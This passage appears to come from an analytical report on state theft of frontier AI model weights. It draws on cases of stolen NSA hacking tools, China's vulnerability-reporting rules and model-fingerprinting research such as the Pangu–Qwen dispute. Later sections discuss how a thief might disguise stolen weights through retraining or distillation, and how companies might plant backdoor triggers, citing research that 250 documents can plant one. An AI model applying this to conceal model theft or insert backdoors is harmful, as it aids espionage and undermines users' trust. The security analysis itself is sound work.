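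If so, the service remained the holder, because the company returned the results and did not decide how to use them. Dorfman's sources contrasted this with an older practice, where the services sent stolen designs to defence companies, which kept them for their own products. A service that had a stolen AI model but too few computers to run it could try either approach. The newer approach would let the service keep control, but would be harder to enforce, because the company would know how valuable the model was and could use it in its own business.

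### How software flaws reach the state

Chinese companies also hand over zero-days, which make theft possible. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

In July 2021 China introduced rules that require every company operating in the country to report security flaws to the government within 48 hours. The company must do this before it fixes the flaw or makes it public (Temple-Raston, 2024). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says the duty also applies to researchers. According to the BfV, the reports go into several databases that all the relevant security agencies can read.

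Suppose engineers in Shenzhen find a flaw in an American email server on a Monday. They must report it by Wednesday, but the American company may need weeks to write and distribute a fix. Until then, any state hacker who has read the report can use the flaw.

The MSS can also get software flaws through the China National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to its software-review centre. Companies apply to become partners of the database and must then supply new flaws every year. i-Soon, at the lowest of three partner levels, had to supply at least five ordinary flaws a year.

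The police had their own source of software flaws in the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest where competitors demonstrated 30 successful attacks on American software in 2021. Wu and Chen wrote to each other that the police ministry had obtained the contest's flaws and passed them to Jiangsu province, where they went to the police in the city of Wuxi. Wu believed the ministry did this every year, but only for "strong provinces". The code that arrived showed that a flaw existed, but it still needed a good deal of work before anyone could use it to break in. i-Soon lacked the skill to do that work and decided to wait until somebody else had done it.

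The reporting rules prove that the state has early access to vulnerabilities, but not how often it uses that access. In December 2022, The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* cited a Microsoft report as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission stated more definitely that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities people submit to the government. Temple-Raston reported that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had also traced the flow of vulnerabilities to state-sponsored hackers.

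### Sharing tools and sharing access

Many Chinese hacking groups use the same software. ShadowPad, a program for controlling other people's computers, has circulated privately since at least 2015, and Recorded Future has found more than thirteen Chinese groups using it. i-Soon very likely sold access to it. Recorded Future (2023) attributed this kind of sharing to shared developers and to China's policy on software flaws.

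A supplier loses little by selling a tool to one more customer, though each sale makes antivirus companies more likely to learn to recognise the tool. The supplier can also keep control of what it sells. The Chengdu company NoSugarTech let i-Soon use a flaw in QQ on a pay-per-use basis, an arrangement much like originator control.

Passing on access to a particular network is riskier. In 2025 Trend Micro's *Premier Pass-as-a-Service* described how the hacking group Earth Estries gave another group, Earth Naga (also known as Flax Typhoon), access to systems it had already hacked. Both had targeted governments and telephone companies, and their recent joint victims included a retailer and government bodies in the Asia-Pacific region. The security company thought such cooperation was becoming more common and sorted it into four types.

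Shared victims alone are weaker evidence. Trend Micro's *Inside Shadow-Earth-053* reports that a related group had also broken into nearly half of one group's targets, using identical tools. The two groups may have been working together, or they may have bought their tools from the same supplier and chosen the same unpatched email servers. Contractors sometimes know who else is working on a target. HarfangLab's list of i-Soon's targets marks the British foreign ministry as already taken by another contractor.

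The case of Earth Estries is the clearest of these, but it does not establish that the MSS and the PLA share access, because Trend Micro identified only hacking groups, and two groups may work for the same ministry or even the same contractor. Earth Estries could let another group into a network without losing its own access. A service would give up much more by handing over the only copy of a stolen design, and no public case shows one Chinese service doing that for another.

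## American hacking tools in foreign hands

Stolen hacking tools are the nearest precedent for stolen AI models. A hacking tool is a computer file, so a thief can leave the original in place and use a copy at once, without having to manufacture anything. Between 2014 and 2017, hackers working for China, North Korea and Russia obtained tools that the NSA had apparently built. Two Chinese groups had theirs before the tools became public, while the North Koreans and Russians are only known to have used them afterwards.

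Security companies call the makers of these tools the Equation Group, and researchers generally believe the group was the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. The tools relied on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in Microsoft Windows. Keeping the flaws secret kept the tools working, but it also left American computers open to anyone else who learned of them.

### Buckeye and the captured backdoor

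On 31 March 2016 a Chinese group, known to security companies as Buckeye or APT3, attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an American program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group had been spying since at least 2009, mainly on American organisations, and researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three alleged members, who worked for a security company in Guangzhou.

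DoublePulsar did not become public until April 2017, so Buckeye must have obtained it some other way. Symantec, the security company that uncovered the case, suggests in *Buckeye* that the group may have copied the tool from an American attack. An intruder who attacks a computer over a network has to send part of the tool across that network. If Buckeye was recording the traffic, its engineers could have worked out which flaw the Americans were using and built their own version.

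Several details fit this explanation. Buckeye delivered the American backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, which relied on a second Windows flaw that the NSA's equivalents did not use. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the program that managed the American tools. FuzzBunch would normally have stayed on the American attackers' own computers, so it would not have appeared in recorded traffic. A disloyal insider, or someone who broke into an NSA server, might well have taken FuzzBunch too. Symantec considered both possibilities and found less support for them.

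Buckeye's DoublePulsar differed from the version that leaked later. It appeared to work on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise. Symantec thought the original developers might have added that layer. If so, Buckeye had captured a more recent American version than the one that became public. The group also improved its own delivery tool, which by September 2016 could attack a wider range of computers.

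Symantec did not find the tools in use against American targets, CBS News reported. Avoiding American networks would have been sensible, since the NSA was most likely to recognise its own tools, but Buckeye's reasons are unknown. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing". The 2017 leak let researchers compare Buckeye's version with an original. Symantec published its findings in 2019, about three years after the first known attack.

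Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its tools until at least September 2018 and was still developing Bemstour in March 2019. Symantec suggested that Buckeye may have replaced the tools that researchers could recognise, or passed some of its other tools to an associated group. In an attack in Luxembourg, Bemstour was delivered by malware that Symantec had never seen Buckeye use. Another security company had seen that malware alongside Buckeye's tools, which makes it more likely that the attackers were Buckeye or close associates.

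If Buckeye did pass the tools on, the recipient could have been another team at the same contractor, a different MSS office or even a PLA unit. There is no public evidence that another Chinese service received them, but this doesn't show that the tools were hoarded, because security companies usually learn of a tool only when someone uses it on a computer they can examine.

### The tool that APT31 copied

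In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw and reported that a Chinese group, APT31, had been exploiting it. The group's tool gave an intruder who was already inside a Windows computer full control of it. American prosecutors later tied APT31 to the MSS's office in Hubei province. Microsoft had no apparent reason to suspect that the tool was American. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) of the security company Check Point showed that it was a copy of an American tool. They named the copy Jian, after a double-edged Chinese sword.

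Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs containing an unusual piece of Jian's code and found two among the leaked American files, which dated from 2013. One of them, EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian.

Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so the researchers compared details that didn't affect how the tools worked. Both tools used the same arbitrary numbers and the same one-letter window name, which American tools had used since 2008. Both also contained the same pair of Asian characters. Colleagues fluent in Chinese, Japanese and Korean agreed that the pair meant nothing in any of those languages.

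Jian's mistakes showed that APT31 had copied the American tool, EpMe. Jian contained instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. APT31 had no known use for these instructions, but the Americans had a reason to include them, because EpMe shared code with another tool that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's developers had also changed only part of a numbering scheme, which gave one value two contradictory meanings, and had left in a note that described the wrong kind of flaw. Jian worked even though its developers apparently did not fully understand it.

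The core of Jian dates from October 2014 and the finished version from May 2015. APT31 used it until Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, caught it and told Microsoft, so the target was probably American. The tool's origin stayed hidden for nearly four more years, although anyone could have downloaded the leaked original and compared the two. When Microsoft blamed APT31, outsiders had little reason to ask whether the group had found the flaw itself, so APT31 did not need to invent a cover story.

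Unlike Buckeye, APT31 had the actual American files, in versions for both older and newer types of processor. Itkin and Cohen suggest three ways it could have acquired them:

- catching them during an American attack on a Chinese target
- catching them during an American attack on a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring
- breaking into the NSA's own hacking infrastructure

In the first two cases, the NSA would have lost the tool by using it. Allied commanders ran a similar risk with Ultra, though a careless attack could only reveal to the Germans that someone was reading their messages, not give them a working copy of Bletchley's methods.

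APT31 wrapped Jian in a "packer", a layer of code that makes a program harder to examine. Itkin and Cohen found the same packer, or close variants, on malware that researchers attribute exclusively to Chinese groups. One sample from September 2018 contained an exploit for a different Windows flaw. This is good evidence that Chinese hackers shared a packer or its supplier, as they did with ShadowPad, but not that APT31 shared the American exploit. Buckeye and APT31 both had links to the MSS, but no public report shows that either group had the other's American tools. The groups may have deliberately kept their tools separate, or researchers may not have found the other copies.

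### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers invited bids for a collection of Equation Group tools. It released samples over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 it published the most damaging set for free, including EternalBlue, which let malware spread from one Windows computer to another.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Many suspected Russia, while others suspected an NSA insider. Accounts of where the files came from also differ. Nghia Pho, a former NSA employee, pleaded guilty in 2017 to taking secret material home, and someone had reportedly stolen some of the same files from his home computer, according to *In media res*, an article on the American national security blog emptywheel.

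The group's publicity also made the tools less useful. On 8 January 2017 it posted a list of files that showed it had the Eternal tools, which gave the NSA three months' warning that they might be released. Microsoft cancelled its February security update and fixed the main flaws on 14 March. By the time EternalBlue was public, people with a supported version of Windows could already install the fix.

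North Korean hackers were among the first to use EternalBlue. Their program, WannaCry, locked a computer's files and demanded payment. Early versions appeared between February and April 2017, but they could spread only inside a network where the attackers had already stolen passwords, so they hit few victims. On 9 May RiskSense, an American security company, published its own reconstruction of EternalBlue so that testers could check their clients' computers. Three days later a new version of WannaCry was spreading by itself around the world.

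The US Department of Justice, which charged the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok in 2018, said researchers at BAE Systems had concluded that the hackers behind WannaCry probably copied some of RiskSense's code. The hackers therefore needed neither a source inside the NSA nor the skill to reverse-engineer EternalBlue. Someone using a North Korean internet address had visited a RiskSense researcher's blog on five days between 23 April and 12 May 2017.

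No court has tested the charges, and emptywheel doubts that North Korea was responsible. The blog notes that the FBI's account left out the January announcement, and that the same North Korean address was visiting Microsoft's technical website from 23 March, before EternalBlue was public. The visits are weak evidence either way, because the FBI could not tell which pages the visitor had read. The first version of WannaCry shared code with earlier malware from the same North Korean hackers, which is stronger evidence of North Korea's responsibility and is not weakened by the January announcement.

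The Russian attack came on 27 June. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes it to Unit 74455, the GRU unit that had helped to publish the Democrats' stolen emails a year earlier. The malware, NotPetya, entered through accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It demanded a ransom but was not designed to keep track of the codes needed to unlock the files. According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), Microsoft's fix did not stop NotPetya because the malware combined EternalBlue with a common password-stealing program. It could use passwords stolen from a single computer without the update to reach others that had it.

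Unit 74455 could have had EternalBlue before the leak, although there is no public evidence that it did. After the leak, the SVR and the FSB could each download a copy, so it hardly mattered whether Unit 74455 shared the tool with them. The same was true of North Korea's other services.

### Quiet use and the free-for-all

| User | First known copy or use | Microsoft's fix for the American flaw | American origin became public |
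|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | March 2016 | March 2017 | 2019 |
| APT31 | October 2014 | March 2017 | February 2021 |
| WannaCry's authors | May 2017 | March 2017 | April 2017 |
| GRU | June 2017 | March 2017 | April 2017 |

The two Chinese groups had their tools while no fix existed, and few of their attacks are known. The hackers known to have used the tools only after the leak needed victims who had not installed the update, but they did far more visible damage.

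Axelrod and Iliev's model helps explain the hurry. Once thousands of people have the same tool, one group can no longer make it last longer by holding back. Its chance of surviving unused (*P*) therefore equals its chance of surviving use (*S*), and the best threshold is zero, which means using it at every opportunity. In the wartime example, a source with a 0.3 chance of surviving use was worth about 0.82. If its chance of surviving unused also falls from 0.9 to 0.3, it is still worth about 0.68 because the holder now uses it more often. Publication therefore removed most of the reason to wait but still left each new holder with a valuable tool.

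The damage also depended on the attackers' aims. Buckeye wanted lasting access to networks, which a conspicuous attack would have ruined, while WannaCry's creators wanted money and the GRU wanted to damage Ukraine. A service intent on sabotage could have done even more harm with a secret copy before a fix became available in March 2017.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the malware on the first evening. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched computers or ones running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer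 supported, although the service's technical agency had issued warnings in March and April.

The health department later put the NHS's costs at £92 million, Digital Health (2018) reported. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017). The attackers earned far less, between $150,000 and $386,900 according to estimates given by the CyberPeace Institute.

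NotPetya was more expensive. Crosignani and colleagues found that eight listed companies reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. They estimated that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion because they could not get goods and services they depended on.

NotPetya's worldwide damage is usually estimated at up to $10 billion, the figure given in CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. That may be too low. The eight companies were all outside Ukraine, but the security company ESET placed 80 percent of the damage inside it, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If ESET was measuring money, direct losses alone would have exceeded $9 billion. This calculation is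 invalid if ESET was counting infected computers.

### Where a model differs from a hacking tool

APT31's experience suggests that a thief could use a stolen AI model without understanding how its makers built it. A stolen chip design, by contrast, was of limited use to East German engineers who lacked the right factory.

The two Chinese cases also resemble two ways of copying a model. Buckeye probably rebuilt a tool from what it observed on a network, which is similar to distillation, where a developer trains a model on a stronger one's answers. APT31 had the actual files, like a thief who has stolen a model's weights. The NSA had to send its tools onto other people's networks to use them, but an AI company can keep the weights on its own computers and send customers only the answers. A rival is therefore less likely to capture the weights by watching the model in use.

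The analogy between stolen hacking tools and stolen AI models fails most clearly after the theft. A hacking tool works only while its targets have the flaw it exploits. EpMe and Jian stopped working on any computer that installed Microsoft's March 2017 update, and Microsoft did not need to know who had copies of the tools. An AI company cannot disable stolen weights this way, because the thief runs them on computers the company does not control. The stolen model will fall behind newer ones, but it will keep all the abilities it had when it was stolen.

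Hacking tools can also remain useful after they are exposed. More than a million computers were still at risk from WannaCry's method two years after the attack, according to the CyberPeace Institute. But each use of a secret exploit can lead to a fix that makes it much less valuable, as APT31 found when Lockheed Martin caught Jian. Using stolen weights does not make them less valuable in this way, though the holder might lose access to the company's next model, or provoke retaliation, if investigators recognised the stolen one.

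This also changes what a service risks by sharing. If Buckeye had shared an exploit with a careless PLA unit, that unit could have ruined it for Buckeye too. Sharing a model's weights would make discovery more likely, but the first copy would keep working whatever the second holder did.

Publishing stolen weights could therefore have longer-lasting effects than the Shadow Brokers' leak. Hospitals and shipping companies could protect themselves from EternalBlue by installing an existing update. If a published model could find new flaws, no single update would be enough, because software makers would have to fix the flaws one at a time while anyone with enough computers kept looking for more.

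## What would reveal a stolen AI model

An AI company can discover the theft of its model either when its security staff find traces of the break-in or when somebody recognises the model as the thief uses it. Finding the break-in depends mostly on the company's defences. Recognising the model depends on how much the thief's use of it gives outsiders to examine, which can be a great deal or almost nothing.

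### The copy and the way back in

Suppose Norland's state security service, which stole the radar drawings, breaks into an AI company in Sutland and copies its newest model. The copy will keep working even if the company discovers the theft. The service also has hidden access to the company's network, which it could use to steal the next model and the researchers' notes on how to train it. If the company discovered the theft, the service would probably lose this access within days or weeks.

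Hiding the theft therefore mainly protects the access. It also lets Norland deny the theft and avoid retaliation, such as the sanctions and expulsions that Russia suffered after the 2016 election.

Access to an AI company may not last long even if the thief does nothing with the model. The company replaces computers, changes passwords and pays people to look for intruders. In the wartime example, a source had a 0.9 chance of surviving each period unused (*P*) and a 0.3 chance of surviving use (*S*). Suppose that Norland's access has only an even chance of surviving unused, so that *P* is 0.5, and leave the other numbers as they were. The threshold is then

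*T* = 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.3) × *V* = 0.18*V*,

and the equation for the value of the source becomes 0.55*V* = (1 − *T*)²/2. Together they give *V* ≈ 0.70 and *T* ≈ 0.13. Norland should pass up only 13 percent of its opportunities, because access that it will probably lose anyway is not worth much protection.

| Case | Use when stakes exceed (*T*) | Value (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime source (*P* = 0.9, *S* = 0.3) | 0.44 | 0.82 |
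| Access to an AI company (*P* = 0.5, *S* = 0.3) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| The same access, with retaliation | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Wartime source whose gains shrink by a third each period | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The third row adds retaliation, which Axelrod and Iliev's formula leaves out. The assumptions are that using the model adds 0.2 to the chance that Sutland identifies the thief, and that retaliation would hurt Norland as much as the largest possible gain would help it. Fear of retaliation then matters more than fear of losing access, but the threshold is still well below the wartime one.

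Models also become outdated quickly. Lohn (2026) reports in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. If that gap holds, Chinese companies will be able to build a model as good as one stolen today in six months. Lohn's example of a tempting target was Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that was not available to the public when he testified in April 2026. In June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

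The last row of the table shows how much ageing weakens the case for waiting. If the gains from use shrink by a third each period, the effect is the same as cutting *w*, the weight on the next period, from 0.9 to 0.6, which roughly halves the threshold.

A stolen model loses value as it ages, but access to the company stays valuable because the company keeps training new models. A service with a secure, long-lasting route into the company might reasonably hold back for years to protect its chance to steal later models, even though the copy it already had would be nearly worthless by then.

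### Fingerprints in the weights

A model begins as a file of random numbers, called weights, which training then adjusts. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they learn from the same text. A copied model keeps much of the pattern in the original's weights, even after further training. Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint. Comparing two models' fingerprints usually requires access to both models' weights, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

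Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, checked that their test detects shared weights rather than shared training text. They trained four small models, one for each combination of two random starting points and two collections of text. The test linked the models with the same starting point and found no link between models that shared only the text. It also linked Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to its predecessor Qwen2-7B, despite heavy further training.

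The main worry with such tests is false accusations. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tested 141 pairs of unrelated models and found that the scores were spread about as evenly as chance would produce. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) built a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model file that might be 15 gigabytes. They compared 15 published models, whose makers had documented their origins, with eight possible parents each. The tool named the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons.

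That is a good result from a small trial. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent could pass them all by luck. The makers of the tested models had also been open about the models' origins, which a thief would not be. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that other researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, so a negative result does not clear a suspect.

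Tests on weights cannot detect distillation at all, because a distilled model has its own weights, with no trace of the original's.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, or learned numbers. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

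*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method for comparing language models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains four tables of numbers that control how it relates words to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table's numbers, which measures how widely they vary. Plotting the standard deviations from the first layer to the last gives four curves for each model. The researchers then measured how closely two models' curves matched, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.

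Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927 on average, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues inferred that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, which means copying parts of a small model into a larger one and training the result further. Alibaba had openly upcycled one of its own models, and that model's curves had also kept their shape.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first of its size built entirely on Huawei's own chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Alibaba gave Reuters no immediate comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

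The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in the program code that Huawei published with the model. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Huawei said it had followed open-source licences and marked copyright clearly. This is a reasonable partial answer, because developers often reuse published code for running a model without reusing the weights. According to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, an anonymous person claiming to work for Huawei then alleged that the company had used other firms' models. Nobody has publicly confirmed who that person was.

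Critics on Chinese forums reasonably objected that standard deviations were too crude to prove copying. Each curve has only one number per layer, and Yoon and colleagues found scores of up to 0.9 between different models in the Qwen family, so a score of 0.927 was less unusual than it seemed.

HonestAGI's online repository soon disappeared. Bin Adil and Aamir later wrote that no neutral party could rerun the numbers, but Huawei had published the model, so others could run their own tests. In August 2025 Zhang and Goldstein did so with a more demanding method. Every model stores a table with a row of numbers for each word or piece of a word it knows. Pangu and Qwen had 101,486 of these pieces in common. They checked whether the columns of one model's table matched the columns of the other's, one to one. Independent training leaves the columns in no particular order, so a good match across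 thousands of them is extremely unlikely to be luck.

The columns matched. The estimated probability of such a match between unrelated models was 10^-3,222,373, far below the recommended threshold of about 10^-23. The study concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

The exact figure means little, because it comes from an approximation and a mistake in the procedure would be far more likely. But the same test found no link between two other large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The evidence that Pangu and Qwen share weights is therefore strong, and much stronger than HonestAGI's original case. Yoon and colleagues wrote that core contributors at Huawei were "probably aware of their misconduct", but measuring weights cannot show who knew.

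Alibaba had given Qwen2.5-14B away, so the dispute was about credit and honesty, not the theft of a secret. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), yet people with no inside information made the accusation four days after its release. They could do so because both models' weights were public. If Norland kept a stolen model on its own computers, Sutland's company would have only its own model's weights and could not make the same comparison.

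### Recognising a model from its answers

An investigator who can question a suspect model but cannot see its weights has to rely on its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of the training text. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier. The company that trained the original model has a record of the order, which it normally shuffles at random. The company can measure how well the suspect model predicts each passage and check whether it predicts later passages better. If the suspect has no connection to the company's training run, any such pattern is due to chance.

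Researchers tested whether they could recognise 41 models that others had made by further training two families of open models. For all but six, the probability of getting the result by chance was about one in 100 million or less. One model was still recognisable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the test then needed queries totalling 256 million tokens, enough that a company would notice a customer sending them.

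Investigators often have only text that the suspect model wrote. For such cases, Kuditipudi and colleagues' cheaper test needed several hundred thousand tokens, the length of a few long novels. A second test needed only a few hundred tokens, but the company had to repeat the last part of its training run several times with the training text in a different order, which would be expensive for a frontier model. At the largest size they tried, 7 billion parameters, a typical sample of 640 tokens gave a result that would occur by chance about one time in 700, and many samples gave much weaker evidence.

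Simpler tests are cheap but less accurate. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, a colour or a city, in four languages, at a total cost of less than $35. Each model gave some answers more often than others. When the test was set so that false matches and false rejections were equally common, each occurred 7.3 percent of the time. An investigator who checked 100 unrelated products against a stolen model would therefore get about seven false matches. The nearest match belonged to the right family of models only 59.5 percent of the time, though guessing would have been right 18.4 percent of the time.

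Bruckner also could not distinguish the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own, from those of a Qwen model. *Forty Questions* (2026) confirmed that each was the other's closest match, but cautioned that this did not prove that one came from the other. That caution is justified because, according to Kuditipudi and colleagues, models that different teams train independently on similar text can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

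A company can also mark its model deliberately. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in what a model writes, such as a slight preference for words on a secret list. Software that runs alongside the model usually adds it, so a thief who took only the weights would produce text without it. Some developers instead train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret question. That behavior is stored in the weights, so the stolen copy would have it too, but Yoon and colleagues warn that further training can erase both kinds of mark.

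The crudest clue is a model that names another company as its maker. This is easy to notice but proves very little, because a new model can also learn a rival's name through distillation or from the many chatbot responses on the internet, some of which introduce the chatbot by name. A thief would surely check for this clue before letting anyone else use the model.

### How each use exposes the thief

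| Use of the stolen model | What outsiders can examine | Likeliest way for the company to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis inside one service | Nothing | A defector, or a spy in the service |
| Hacking operations | Code and traces on victims' computers | Abilities that no known model of the thief's country has |
| Helping to train a company's own model | The new model's answers, and perhaps its weights | Unexplained progress, or an informant in the company |
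| Running a public product | Unlimited answers, and perhaps the weights | Tests on answers or weights |

A service that uses the model only to translate intercepted messages, search stolen files or study the model's own abilities exposes very little. Lohn noted that stealing an unreleased model is the only way a state could learn what it can do. Such use leaves *S* almost equal to *P* in the formula, so the threshold is close to zero and the service has no reason to wait. The main risk is that a member of its own staff will reveal the theft, as Vetrov revealed the KGB's theft of Western technology.

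Hacking leaves more evidence, because victims and security companies can collect the attackers' code and work out how they behaved. Most of this evidence is short or highly technical text, which existing tests handle poorly, and investigators would still have to suspect a particular model before its maker could help. Even if an attack shows signs of an American model, the attacker may have had an account. Chinese hackers have already used Anthropic's models this way. Anthropic could check its records, though, and if an attack clearly used its model but matched no customer's activity, that would be good evidence of theft.

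A company with help from the stolen model would use it to write training examples for its own model, mark that model's answers or suggest improvements to the training code. The company's model would have its own weights, so a weight test would find nothing. Its answers might resemble the stolen model's, but they would also do so if the company had bought access to the original model and distilled it, which American AI companies already accuse Chinese developers of doing.

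This amounts to sanitisation, because distillation is a less sensitive source that could plausibly explain the new model's abilities. An accusation of distillation would be embarrassing, but it would not lead anyone to look for an intruder in the American company's network. Like a sanitised report, the new model would probably lose part of what was in the original.

A public product that runs the stolen weights under a new name is also a form of sanitisation, but a much weaker one. Customers receive the model's abilities with a false account of their origin. Retraining the model to use a different name and style is like redrawing the radar plans in another institute's style. Users may believe the false account, but the model's original developers would have a good chance of recognising their work, and anyone could ask the product as many questions as they liked. If the company also published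 the weights, it would be in the same position as Huawei.

Even so, the formula does not rule out a public product. If releasing one left only a 0.1 chance of keeping the access, with *P* still at 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.21. A government that strongly wanted a commercial success could decide the gain was worth the exposure, particularly if it no longer expected to steal the next model. The risk of retaliation would then be the main reason not to release the product.

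### The thief's fear of planted faults

A stolen model may also be a trap. In the 1980s the Americans fed altered technology to Soviet buyers. An AI company could in principle do something similar by training its model to behave differently in response to a particular word or situation, called a trigger. The model might write sound code for months, then insert a weakness whenever a request mentioned a certain navy.

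Lohn told the commission that Chinese officials were surely aware of such risks, since Beijing's rules for its own AI developers reflect a fear that a model can carry its designer's views or respond to its developer's triggers. He thought they had probably read American research showing that 250 documents can plant a trigger in a model. That number matters more to a thief than to the company that trains the model, which can add as many documents as it likes. Nobody could expect to find 250 documents by reading a frontier model's training text, and a thief who took only the weights would not have the text to search.

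In the research, which Anthropic published, the trigger only made a model write gibberish. A fault that caused subtle damage and also passed a suspicious buyer's tests would be harder to build. The company would also have to put the fault in a model its own customers use, and risk one of them setting it off.

Lohn's other example concerns copying a model by training another one on its answers. In the spring of 2026 some of Anthropic's program code leaked, including a routine meant to poison models built to copy its product this way. The routine was part of the software around the model, so stolen weights would not contain it. Norland's officers would still learn from it that an AI company was willing to plant false material for people who copied its work.

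Suspicion of sabotage could by itself reduce a stolen model's value. Lohn cites CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, writes less secure code when a user claims to work for Tibetans or Uighurs. Models can pick up odd, unintended behaviour from their training. If Norland's engineers found something similar in the stolen model, they could not easily tell whether it was sabotage or an accident, and they could not ask the maker.

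The safest tasks for such a model are those where the user can check the result. If it reports a flaw in a rival's software, a hacker can test it. A summary of 10,000 intercepted messages is much harder to check, because an officer would have to read the messages to learn that the model had left out the important one. So a planted fault could do the most damage before anyone noticed if the model is used for quiet analysis, which is also the use that best hides the theft.

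Thorough testing would help, but the best people to do it probably work for Norland's AI companies and universities. The service would have to admit them to the compartment, and each person added would make Sutland more likely to learn of the theft.

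## Which organisation would hold a stolen AI model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, though some known incidents come close. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In testimony in April 2026, Lohn described how China recruits researchers, obtains smuggled chips and trains models on American models' answers, but he reported no theft of weights.

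This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Researchers took years to recognise the American tools that Buckeye and APT31 were using, and a service that kept a stolen model on its own computers would leave them much less to find. Any forecast of who would hold such a model has to rely on the organisations' motives and on how states have treated models they could get in other ways.

### Four possible outcomes

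Suppose Norland's state security service has copied the newest model of Sutland's leading AI company. The service could keep the model, the armed forces could take it, or a Norland AI company could receive it, openly or in disguise. Norland's leader could also order a closed joint programme, with intelligence officers, soldiers and company engineers working on the model at one guarded site. The user numbers below are rough guesses.

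| Outcome | Users | Disguise | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service keeps the model | Dozens to a few hundred officers | Very little, because outsiders never see the model | The army and the companies, which may not know that it exists |
| The military takes it | Possibly thousands, in several commands | A false domestic origin for most units | The service, which loses the credit and perhaps its access to the victim |
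| A company receives it | A few engineers at first, then perhaps millions of customers | Retraining, or a claim that the company distilled the original | Rival companies, and the service if the product exposes the theft |
| The leader creates a joint programme | Hundreds of vetted staff | A cover story for the whole site | The service, which gives up sole control, and companies whose researchers are drafted |

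Weights are easy to copy, so one outcome can lead to another. For example, the intelligence service might use the model alone for three months and then have to give the army a copy.

The intelligence service's main advantage is that it can start using the model at once, without asking anyone. Its hackers need software flaws, and it has more stolen files than its officers can read. Lohn pointed out that AI companies also have a backlog of thousands of newly found flaws, so a break-in might yield ways into other networks as well as the model. A service that hacks foreign governments would know how to use both the flaws and the model.

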